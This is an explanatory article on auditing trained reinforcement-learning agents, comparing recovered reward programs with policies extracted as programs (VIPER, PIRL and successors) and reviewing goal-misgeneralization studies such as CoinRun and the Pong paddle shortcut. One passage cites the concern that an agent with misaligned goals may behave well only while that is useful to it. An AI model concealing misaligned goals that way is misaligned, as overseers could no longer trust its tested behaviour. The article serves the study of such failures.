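# Recovering a trained agent's reward as a program versus extracting its policy as a program

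## Policies, rewards and what an auditor wants to know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in some environment. Its designers supply a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the agent repeat actions that are followed by high scores more often. Today the agent is usually a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can predict its behaviour by reading them. Researchers have therefore tried to restate trained agents as short programs that a person can check line by line.

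Such a program can take two forms. A policy program gives an action for each situation, and can be a decision tree or code in a small language. A reward program scores each situation so that the agent's behaviour earns a high total. It can be code, a formula or an automaton (a simple machine that steps through a fixed set of states). For a delivery robot, a policy program might contain the line "if a box blocks the hallway, turn left", and a reward program the line "add 1 for every parcel at its address". An auditor, anyone who must judge a trained agent before others rely on it, wants to know which form gives more information about what the agent will do in situations nobody has observed yet.

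### The parts of a decision problem

Both forms rest on the same model, the Markov decision process. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states and a reward function. In a toy example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor with ten cells, numbered 1 to 10, and a coin lies in cell 10. The agent can press LEFT or RIGHT, and each press moves it one cell unless a wall at either end stops it. In training, an episode (one run through the task) ends when the agent reaches the coin.

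| Term | Formula | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| State | s ∈ S | the pair (agent's cell, coin's cell); at the start, (1, 10) |
| Action | a ∈ A | LEFT or RIGHT |
| Dynamics | T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | RIGHT takes the agent from cell 4 to cell 5 with probability 1 |
| Policy | π(s) = a | RIGHT in every cell |
| Reward function | R(s), a number | 1 on the coin, 0 elsewhere |
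| Return | R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 from cell 1 |
| Q-function | Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over s′ | in cell 9: 0.9 for RIGHT, about 0.73 for LEFT |

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives; the corridor figures use γ = 0.9. V(s′) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s′ and follows the policy from there. In cell 9, RIGHT puts the agent on the coin one step later, which is worth 0.9. LEFT takes it back to cell 8, so it reaches the coin after three steps, which is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, writes the Q-function this way and derives the optimal policy from it by choosing the action with the largest Q in each state.

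### From reward to behaviour and back

An agent needs a way to turn a reward function and the dynamics into a choice of action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this a planner: a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy, p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases. Given the coin reward, a planner that computes Q-values exactly returns RIGHT in every cell. A greedy planner, which counts only the reward of the next step, scores LEFT and RIGHT equally in every cell before cell 9. A planner that minimises total reward would keep the agent off the coin forever.

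Inverse reinforcement learning runs in the opposite direction. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and the word "optimal" is an assumption about the planner. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, who recover rewards as Python code, give the classical objective in one line:

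max over R of min over π of [ J(π_E, R) − J(π, R) ]

J is the expected return and π_E is the observed policy. The aim is to find a reward under which the observed policy falls short of the best possible policy by as little as possible. Later methods assume only that better actions are more probable, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that an agent that repeats the same mistake still distorts the inference. A planner and a reward function that together produce a given policy form a decomposition of that policy, and the observer has to supply the planner. Even then, as Ng and Russell found, a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

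### Three meanings of "the agent's reward"

An agent's "reward" can mean any of three things, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives each a separate name.

The training reward is the function the designers used to train the agent. Hubinger and colleagues call it the "base objective" and point out that the agent's actions no longer depend on it once training is over. The designers could delete the reward function and the agent would act exactly as before.

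A rationalising reward is one that the agent's behaviour appears to optimise, and that a perfect method of inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Hubinger and colleagues call it the "behavioral objective" and observe that even a bottle cap has one, if only the trivial reward that assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else.

An internal goal is something represented inside the network that its computation uses to select actions. Hubinger and colleagues reserve their term "mesa-objective" for the stricter case of a network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans and ranks them by an explicit criterion. Internal goals that don't meet this definition are easier to find. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes towards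 cheese. At one layer, 11 of 128 channels tracked where the cheese was. When the researchers overwrote those channels with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most probable action at the deciding junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze. The steering worked only in part, and the network evidently had other cheese-seeking machinery that the team did not find. The team found a representation of where the goal is, which is less than a reward function written into the network.

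Researchers disagree about how much weight to give internal goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to determine an agent's goals. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with misaligned goals may behave well for as long as that is useful to it. They therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations, on a language model moving through a grid, and decoded a coarse map of the model's own position and the target's. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, by contrast, that probing assumes goals sit in the network in some accessible form, whereas goal-directed behaviour may emerge from the interaction between agent and environment. If so, an auditor could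 find no goal in a network whose behaviour is plainly directed at something.

A reward program recovered from behaviour is at most a rationalising reward, meaning one that accounts for the agent's actions. It may not even do that if the method assumed the wrong planner. Because the method uses only actions, two networks that act alike would yield the same program even if they worked differently inside. Showing that the program describes an internal goal takes further evidence, such as the interventions that Mini and colleagues made.

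### What will the agent do where nobody has tested it?

Tests cover a finite set of situations, and the agent will encounter others, so an auditor wants to know what it will do in those. The training reward seems like the obvious place to look, since the designers wrote it and can read it.

Goal misgeneralization is why it does not suffice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term for an agent that stays competent in a changed environment but earns little of its training reward, because it appears to optimise a different one. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether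 the agent had learned to move right or to move to the wall, they made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels went for the coin far more reliably.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the problem can arise even when all the feedback is correct. In one of their cases, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that always did so. At test time the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order. The agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, although training had only ever rewarded correct visits. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a failure of capability rather than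 of goal. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent if its behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well; they do not require the network to represent the goal internally. Goal misgeneralization is thus a gap between the training reward and a rationalising reward, and an auditor who thinks of the right test can establish it without inspecting the network's internals.

Researchers have more recently tried to predict the gap. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, often with a second stage of training on a different object. They then made the agents choose between pairs of objects in 276 new environments. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, so the latest training reward alone was a poor guide to an agent's choices. For 108 agents,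 the researchers gave each object a single score, fitted to some of the agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This result is encouraging for describing agents by what they value, though the fitted and predicted choices came from the same kind of maze.

### Three descriptions of one corridor agent

The corridor is CoinRun with everything else stripped away. Suppose that training has produced an agent which, from cell 1, presses RIGHT nine times and arrives on the coin. Three short programs are candidates for describing it:

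```
policy program:         return RIGHT
coin reward program:    return 1 if agent_cell == coin_cell else 0
cell-10 reward program: return 1 if agent_cell == 10 else 0
```

The policy program matches all nine actions directly. The reward programs need a planner, here one that picks the action with the largest Q, again with γ = 0.9. In cell k, RIGHT is worth 0.9 to the power 10 − k, because the reward is 10 − k steps away. LEFT wastes two steps, one to move away and one to return, so it is worth 0.9 to the power 12 − k, except in cell 1, where the wall blocks the move and LEFT wastes one step. The planner therefore picks RIGHT in all nine cells. The calculation is the same for both reward programs, because the coin is in cell 10 in every training state and the two functions return the same number there.

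*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such training levels "non-distinguishing" because the same behaviour satisfies both the true goal and its proxy. Every training episode in the corridor is of this kind, so no number of extra recordings would favour any of the three programs over the others.

### The claim that a reward is the better description

Researchers preferred the reward to the policy as a description of a task long before anyone wrote recovered rewards as code. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and say that all of reinforcement learning rests on this presupposition. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inverse reinforcement learning, quotes the same words from Ng and Russell.

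A reward is often far simpler to express than the policy that maximises it. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, a table of the policy would need an action for each of 16,384 squares, while the reward needed 64 weights, most of them zero. Armstrong and Mindermann repeat the claim, and Sapora and colleagues give it as a reason to write rewards as code. A reward can also carry over to new situations. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, a car that blindly retraced an expert's path down a highway would crash because the traffic differs every time, but the expert's reasons for the path (keep a safe distance, stay off the kerb, perhaps prefer the middle lane) hold from one drive to the next.

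The corridor gives some reason for caution about this presupposition, however. "Always press RIGHT" is shorter than either reward program, and neither reward program can be used to choose an action without the dynamics and a planner. Abbeel and Ng were also writing about a task that an engineer sets for a learner. They do not promise that their algorithm recovers the expert's true reward, only that the resulting policy performs about as well as the expert. An auditor starts with a finished agent and a reward inferred from its behaviour, and whether that reward is also succinct and transferable needs testing.

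## How VIPER and PIRL turn a neural policy into a tree or program

Two 2018 papers set the pattern for policy extraction. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama) introduced VIPER, which produces a decision tree. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues) introduced PIRL, a framework for finding policies in a small programming language, and a search algorithm called NDPS. Both methods run a trained neural policy, the oracle, on chosen inputs to see which actions it outputs, then look for a readable program that outputs similar ones.

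Both teams meant the program to replace the network. Bastani and colleagues wanted a controller that existing software could prove safe, and Verma and colleagues wanted one that people could also read. An auditor using the same algorithms needs the program to describe the network accurately, so some design choices that make sense for a replacement are awkward for an audit.

### VIPER step by step

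A decision tree is a branching series of comparisons, such as "is the ball's horizontal position below 12?", and every branch ends in a leaf that holds an action. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, builds a tree from labelled examples. It adds one comparison at a time, each time choosing the one that best separates examples with different labels. VIPER uses CART inside a loop:

1. Run the current policy for a number of episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round the current policy is the oracle itself, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
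2. Label every recorded state with the action that the oracle would take there.
3. Add the labelled states to the pool from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the pool, picking each state s with a probability proportional to the weight w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).
5. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new tree. After the last round, compare all the trees on fresh runs and keep the best.

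Here V and Q are those of the oracle.

### Why the states come from the tree's own runs

Steps 1 to 3 come from DAGGER ("dataset aggregation"), an imitation algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. A simpler method, behaviour cloning, records the oracle's runs once and fits a tree to them. But a small error can take the tree into a state that the oracle never visits and the data don't label. In an example from the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a learner slightly misjudges a turn between obstacles and ends up in a dead end that it never saw in training. With DAGGER, the learner makes this mistake during training, and the next round's data include what the oracle would do in the dead end.

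Bastani and colleagues prove an identity that explains why these states matter:

total reward of oracle − total reward of tree = expected sum, over the states s that the tree visits, of [ V(s) − Q(s, tree's action) ]

The bracketed term is the reward lost by taking the tree's action once and following the oracle from then on. The sum runs over the states the tree visits, so it includes the full loss from errors in states that only the tree reaches and leaves out errors in states that only the oracle reaches.

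Experiments agree with the theory. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small policies to publicly available neural agents. DAGGER gave better policies than behaviour cloning on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

### How the weight works

DAGGER treats all disagreements with the oracle as equally bad, and VIPER's weight changes that. Take two invented states from a game like Pong, in which the player moves a paddle to meet a ball:

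| | Ball far away | Ball about to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Q(stay) | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Q(up) | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Q(down) | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Oracle's action | stay | up |
| V(s) | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Weight, V(s) − lowest Q | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Copies among 100 recorded states | 90 | 10 |
| Expected share after resampling | 18% | 82% |

When the ball is far away, the worst action lowers the expected return by only 0.2. When the ball is about to arrive, the worst action lowers it by 8.0, so each copy of this state is 40 times as likely to enter the training set. This state makes up a tenth of the recorded data but about four fifths of the training set for CART.

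Now suppose the tree can have only one leaf, so it must give the same action in every state. On the raw data, CART would choose "stay", which matches the oracle in 90 of the 100 states but loses 7.0 in each of the other ten, an average of 0.7 per state. On the resampled data, it would choose "up", which matches the oracle in only 10 states but loses just 0.18 per state on average. When a tree is too small to match the oracle in every state, weighting the data can reduce the loss of reward even though the tree agrees with the oracle less often.

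Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case of this conflict. An agent starts in the middle of a long row of states, with a reward of T near the left end and a slightly smaller reward, T − α, at the right end. The oracle walks left and steps down onto the larger reward. A policy that always goes left matches the oracle in every state except the one where it should step down, so it earns nothing. Always going right earns almost as much as the oracle, despite differing from it at nearly every step. It is therefore the better substitute in terms of reward, but it is plainly wrong as a description of where the oracle goes.

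VIPER weights every error in a state by the loss from the worst action there, whichever action the tree took. In the row of states, one action always ends the episode with no reward, so nearly every state has the same weight and VIPER would still favour "always left".

The weight also improves the guarantee. In an episode of T steps:

total reward of tree ≥ total reward of oracle − T·ε − c

Here ε is the average weighted error of the best available program on the states from all rounds, and c is constant up to logarithmic factors. The bound for DAGGER subtracts u·T·ε, where ε weights all errors equally and u is the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward. If a single mistake can lose all later reward, u can be as large as T, and the possible loss grows with T². With the weighted error, the loss stays proportional to T as long as the program is accurate in the states where such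 mistakes can happen.

Bastani and colleagues prove that the bound holds with high probability after enough rounds for Q-DAGGER, a general form of the algorithm that needs a convex loss function. Decision trees do not have a convex loss, so VIPER is a heuristic version of Q-DAGGER that the proof does not cover.

### Pong, cart-pole and a fault that the network did not have

The saving in size was large. For Atari Pong, the oracle was a deep Q-network (a network that estimates Q for every action and takes the highest) that played from the screen image and won every round. The trees worked from seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score:

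| Score in Atari Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Trees are also much faster to verify than neural networks. For each of five random states, the team computed how far the input could shift before the 769-node tree changed its action, which took under 2.9 seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for a comparable network on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

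Proving that a controller never loses requires a model of the game, which the team did not have for Atari Pong. They wrote a toy version in which one paddle defends the bottom of the screen and the ball bounces off the other three sides. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that, like the network, reached the maximum score of 250. The team wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Because the tree and the ball's motion both consist of linear pieces, they could express this claim as a formula of linear inequalities. They then gave the formula to Z3, a program that searches for values that would make it false.

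Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The team traced the failure to a region where the tree took a clearly poor action, and fixed it by adding one node at the top of the tree. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not have this fault, but that they could not tell whether it had others. Extraction had introduced the error, and a perfect score did not reveal it. The final proof covers only the repaired tree, so it does not show whether the network is safe.

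In cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A tree with three nodes, one comparison and two actions, earned the maximum reward. Using a linear approximation of the physics, the Z3 solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. The team also tried to prove the stronger property that the system settles at its target, but neither the tree nor the network had this property, because the reward depended only on the pole not falling. They had to extract a new tree from a different oracle, a classical controller with a stability guarantee.

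Harder tasks need bigger trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read in full.

### PIRL and its search algorithm, NDPS

Verma and colleagues define a language for writing policies as programs instead of trees. A program in this language takes the history of the agent's sensor readings and returns an action. It can use constants, arithmetic, if-statements and two operations on histories. `peek(h, -1)` returns the latest reading of sensor h, and `fold` combines the last few readings, for instance by adding them up.

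The language allows far too many programs to search, so a person also supplies a sketch, a restricted grammar that fixes the program's general shape. The team tested the method on TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with a sketch that permitted only PID controllers and if-statements that switch between them. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that moves a quantity towards a target value. Its output is the sum of three terms, which depend on the present error, the errors accumulated over recent readings and how fast the reading is changing. Formally, PIRL is the problem of finding the program within the sketch that earns the most reward.

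Searching for reward directly works badly, because a small edit to a program can change its total reward erratically. NDPS therefore trains a neural policy first and uses distance from it as a smoother guide. For a program e, an oracle N and a set H of recorded histories, the distance is

d(N, e) = Σ over h in H of ‖e(h) − N(h)‖

which adds up how far the program's steering and acceleration values are from the network's.

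NDPS first drives one lap with the network and records the readings in a set H. It builds a pool of programs that come close to the network on this lap, runs them in the simulator and starts from the one with the highest reward. Each round then begins with input augmentation, which uses the same idea as DAGGER. The current program drives a lap, and NDPS adds the readings to H along with the actions the network would have taken. Next, it lists programs with a structure similar to the current one, shortest first, leaving their constants blank. It fills in the constants by Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning numbers when each trial is slow, then moves to the program closest to the network on H and measures its reward. The search stops at the first round that doesn't improve the reward and returns the previous round's program.

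### The TORCS acceleration program, line by line

The best-known product of this search controls acceleration on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks. In the published form each branch contains a complete PID formula, but the two formulas differ only in their target, so the program reduces to this:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - RPM)
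             + 0.01  * (sum of target - RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - latest RPM)
```

`TrackPos` is the car's sideways position relative to the middle of the track, and `RPM` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The car has 29 sensors, and the program reads only these two.

The first four lines set a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 anywhere else. Suppose the engine has been running steadily at 0.42. On the centre line, this is 0.02 below target, so the first term gives 3.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.079 and the second adds 0.001. The total is about 0.08, and the car speeds up. Off the centre line, the same engine speed is 0.02 above target, so the total is about −0.08 and the car slows down.

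The last line has the greatest effect when the engine speed is changing. If the reading has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, this term is 48.79 × (−0.01) ≈ −0.49, which outweighs the other two. The program therefore resists sudden changes in either direction. A separate steering program reads only `TrackPos` and uses the same kind of formula to bring the car back to the middle.

Much of this structure came from people. The sketch already specified PID controllers and conditions for switching between them, and the search supplied the choice of sensors and the constants. The acceleration program for the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, has exactly the same form with higher targets, 0.64 and 0.60. An auditor should not take the tidy structure as evidence that the network computes anything similar. (Whether a target such as 0.44 counts as a goal is a separate question.)

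Verma and colleagues timed the programs over three laps and removed parts of the method in turn to see which ones mattered:

| Driver | Lap on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural oracle | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without an oracle | 2:07.09 | no finisher in 12 hours |
| NDPS without input augmentation | no finisher in 12 hours | no finisher in 12 hours |
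| NDPS without a sketch | no finisher in 12 hours | no finisher in 12 hours |

The oracle, input augmentation and the sketch were all necessary on the harder track. The if-statement made almost no difference on the easier one. The NDPS program took 13% longer per lap than the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% longer on Aalborg. Its steering was smoother, varying only about a quarter as much, and it completed laps on tracks where the network crashed.

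### Where the training reward enters

The training reward influences both methods, and this matters to an auditor who suspects that the agent has learned some other goal.

NDPS explicitly uses reward to choose a program. Verma and colleagues say that their algorithm uses the network only to guide a search for the highest reward, whereas ordinary imitation tries to match the expert. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the search as optimising a mixture of agreement with the network and return. If a round produces a program that copies the network more closely but drives worse, the search ends and discards that program. If the network had a habit that lowered its training reward, such as running past coins, NDPS would tend to prefer programs without the habit, and the auditor would read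 a program that behaves better than the agent.

VIPER labels every state with the oracle's own action, so it has no direct way to correct the agent. The reward enters through the weight, which determines how likely VIPER is to draw each state. Suppose the corridor agent, which always presses RIGHT, is in cell 5 and the coin is in cell 4. The agent will never turn back, so under the training reward V = 0 and Q(RIGHT) = 0, while Q(LEFT) = 0.9. The weight is V minus the lowest Q, which is 0 − 0 = 0, so VIPER never draws this state. The same happens wherever the coin is behind the agent. More generally, the weight is zero whenever the oracle takes the action that is worst by the training reward, and those are the states in which a wrong goal would show most clearly. The corridor tree would still match the agent, since every label is RIGHT. But if an agent's actions varied more, the tree could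 have no data on the choices that reveal the most about its goal.

How serious this is depends on where the Q-values come from. The calculation above used the true Q-function, derived from the dynamics and the training reward. A deep Q-network like the one used for Atari Pong supplies its own estimates and acts on them. If such a network runs past a coin, its estimated value for running on is higher, so the weight is positive. The weight then measures how much the choice of action matters according to the agent's own estimates, which is closer to what an auditor wants.

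Many agents have no Q-function. Kohler and colleagues point out that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, does not compute one. For such agents, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to each action. The weight is then the log-probability of the chosen action minus that of the least likely one. A state where the agent picks RIGHT with probability 0.99 and LEFT with 0.01 gets a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, and a state with 0.6 and 0.4 gets about 0.4. VIPER therefore concentrates on the states where the agent is most decided, regardless of the training reward.

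An auditor who doubts the agent's goal should therefore use log-probability weights or DAGGER's equal weights rather than weights from the true Q-function. The auditor should also pick the final tree by its agreement with the agent, not by its score. Neither precaution helps if all the runs are in the training environment, where the coin never moves.

### What later methods changed

Much of the later work kept the loop of running a program, labelling the states it visits and refitting it, while several groups changed the weighting or the data. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, object that DAGGER, VIPER and PIRL all need an oracle available throughout training. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, records the oracle's runs and Q-values once and fits a linear policy to them. Its objective rewards actions with a high advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and penalises differences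 from the oracle's action probabilities. A constant sets the balance between the two, so a user can favour performance or fidelity to the oracle. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) multiplies each imitation error by a weight that depends on the return that followed, which shifts the training data towards high-value actions. This emphasis is wrong for an audit, because the resulting policy is least accurate in the situations that went badly.

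Weighting by Q does not always help, even when reward is the only aim. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, it gave the best results on Atari games, but plain DAGGER did best on the simulated robots. In both groups, the small policies did worse than their oracles on average. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT, a successor to VIPER that combines several trees, achieves higher fidelity and reward than VIPER.

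VIPER also wastes leaves of a small tree on states the tree never reaches. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) showed this on Frozenlake, a grid of slippery ice with holes. The oracle often crossed the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used leaves to copy it there, but an agent following the small tree never reached that side and kept falling into holes on the left. Vos and Verwer instead use a general-purpose optimisation solver to search for the tree of limited depth that earns the most reward. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play 1, their tree scored 0.68 on the 12-by-12 grid and VIPER's scored 0.19. On tic-tac-toe, where the solver ran out of time, VIPER's tree scored 0.80 and theirs scored 0.43. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) makes the same criticism of imitation. Optimising the tree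 directly is of little use to an auditor, because a tree built without an oracle describes good play in that environment, not the behaviour of any particular agent.

PROPEL, which Verma and other colleagues published in 2019, addresses the mismatch during training. As Rajabpour and colleagues explain, it keeps the neural policy close to what the programming language can express. This makes extraction easier but changes the agent, so PROPEL cannot be used to examine an agent that is already trained.

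Other successors improved the search for programs. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) replaces one expression at a time in the current program and uses the language's type system to skip edits that make no sense. Its test case was a network that swings a pendulum upright. After four rounds the search had found this policy, in which θ is the pendulum's angle from upright and ω its angular velocity:

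torque = sin θ · cos(exp(sign(ω + exp(cos θ)² − 1)))

The program is simpler than it looks because `sign` returns only 1 or −1 (except at exactly zero), so the cosine factor takes just two values, about −0.91 and 0.93. The policy pushes in proportion to sin θ and switches direction according to the angle and the speed. By round 56 the search had produced a 121-token program that resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better. An auditor might want the longer program for that closer resemblance, but a designer would keep the short one.

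*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) replaces the search with a neural network trained to write the symbolic policy. This was more accurate and much faster than a genetic algorithm. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) uses a language model to write the structure of a controller and a numerical optimiser to set its constants, the same split between structure and constants as in NDPS.

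Researchers have also extracted trees from teams of agents. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, grow all the agents' trees together, one level at a time, and discard training examples on which too few of the other agents' trees would give the correct action. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) applies coordinated trees to traffic signals. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) returns to the simplest method, fitting a CART tree to 100,000 recorded decisions for each agent. At a depth of 15, every tree has about 1,800 internal nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes extracted trees to make them readable.

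*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates copying the agent from improving on it, which NDPS combines. The method records the action of a frozen PPO agent in each of the 16,944 reachable states of a small key-and-door puzzle. It then builds an ordered list of rules in the logic language Prolog, such as "move in the direction that leads to the key". A last stage edits the rules and keeps only the changes that raise the exact return. When the agent's training had stopped early, the edited program outperformed the agent in all fifteen runs. An auditor would stop before the last stage, because its edits are chosen to raise the return and may make the program less like the agent.

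Garrido-Merchán also gives a much tighter guarantee. If a program disagrees with the oracle in a share ε of the states that the oracle visits, a standard bound limits the lost return to 2·R·ε/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99 this is 20,000·R·ε, which is too large to be useful unless ε is tiny. The complete record of states allows an exact calculation that adds up the reward at stake only where the program and oracle disagree. The result was typically about 13,700 times tighter. An auditor can also use the record to list every disagreement, but only in environments small enough to enumerate. In CartPole, which has continuous states, the Prolog rules earned less than the trees from CART and VIPER and did not beat them in any of fifteen runs.

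The newest methods in this line of work don't use a neural policy. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) places itself in the tradition of PIRL and VIPER, but a language model proposes the programs and a simulator scores them. *Code to Control* (2026) similarly shows a language model recorded episodes and has it write a Python controller that maximises the return. People can read and test these controllers as they would an extracted tree, but an auditor can't use them to learn about a trained agent, because there isn't one.

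## What an extracted policy shows and hides about the agent

An auditor can see from an extracted tree which inputs decide an agent's actions. In Pong, this exposed a fault that high scores had concealed. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the tree extracted from their Pong agent chose moves by comparing the agent's paddle with the opponent's, although the task is to hit the ball. They called this goal misalignment. The tree is good evidence that the agent depended on the opponent's paddle, but much weaker evidence about the agent's goal.

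### The tree that compared the paddles

Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which choose an action in three stages:

1. An object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects, each with a class, position, previous position, size and colour. In the experiments, a tool called OCAtari read these from the game's memory.
2. A relation extractor computes quantities with plain meanings, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
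3. An action selector picks an action from these quantities. The team trained it as a neural network with two layers of 64 units, then used VIPER to distil that network into a decision tree.

The selector receives only named quantities, so a person can say what every test in the tree is about. A Pong score is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. The SCoBot averaged 17.2, compared with 16.4 for a deep agent (here, a convolutional network that sees only the screen image), 14.6 for human players and −20.7 for random play.

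The team then traced the tree's path for one Pong state and found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. It did so because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the ball's height and the height of the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the steadier signal.

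Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had shown no sign of this. For deep agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a similar map for a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games showed the agent attending to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. Such maps don't show how the network uses the information it is sensitive to. A test on the distance between the paddles does, at least for the states that reach that test.

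### Hiding the opponent and stopping it

Delfosse and colleagues changed the game to test whether the agent generally ignores the ball, since one path through a tree does not prove that it does. In a version called NoEnemy, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, and both the SCoBot and the deep agent dropped to the level of random play. In another, LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

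Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain how LazyEnemy works. They could not edit the game's code, so they overwrite its memory: whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, they reset the opponent's height to its previous value. They tested six deep agents that had trained only on the original game:

| Deep agent | Original Pong | Lazy opponent |
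|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Human players did better against the lazy opponent than against the normal one, so the change had not made the game harder. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA, which has a different network architecture, lost only three points.

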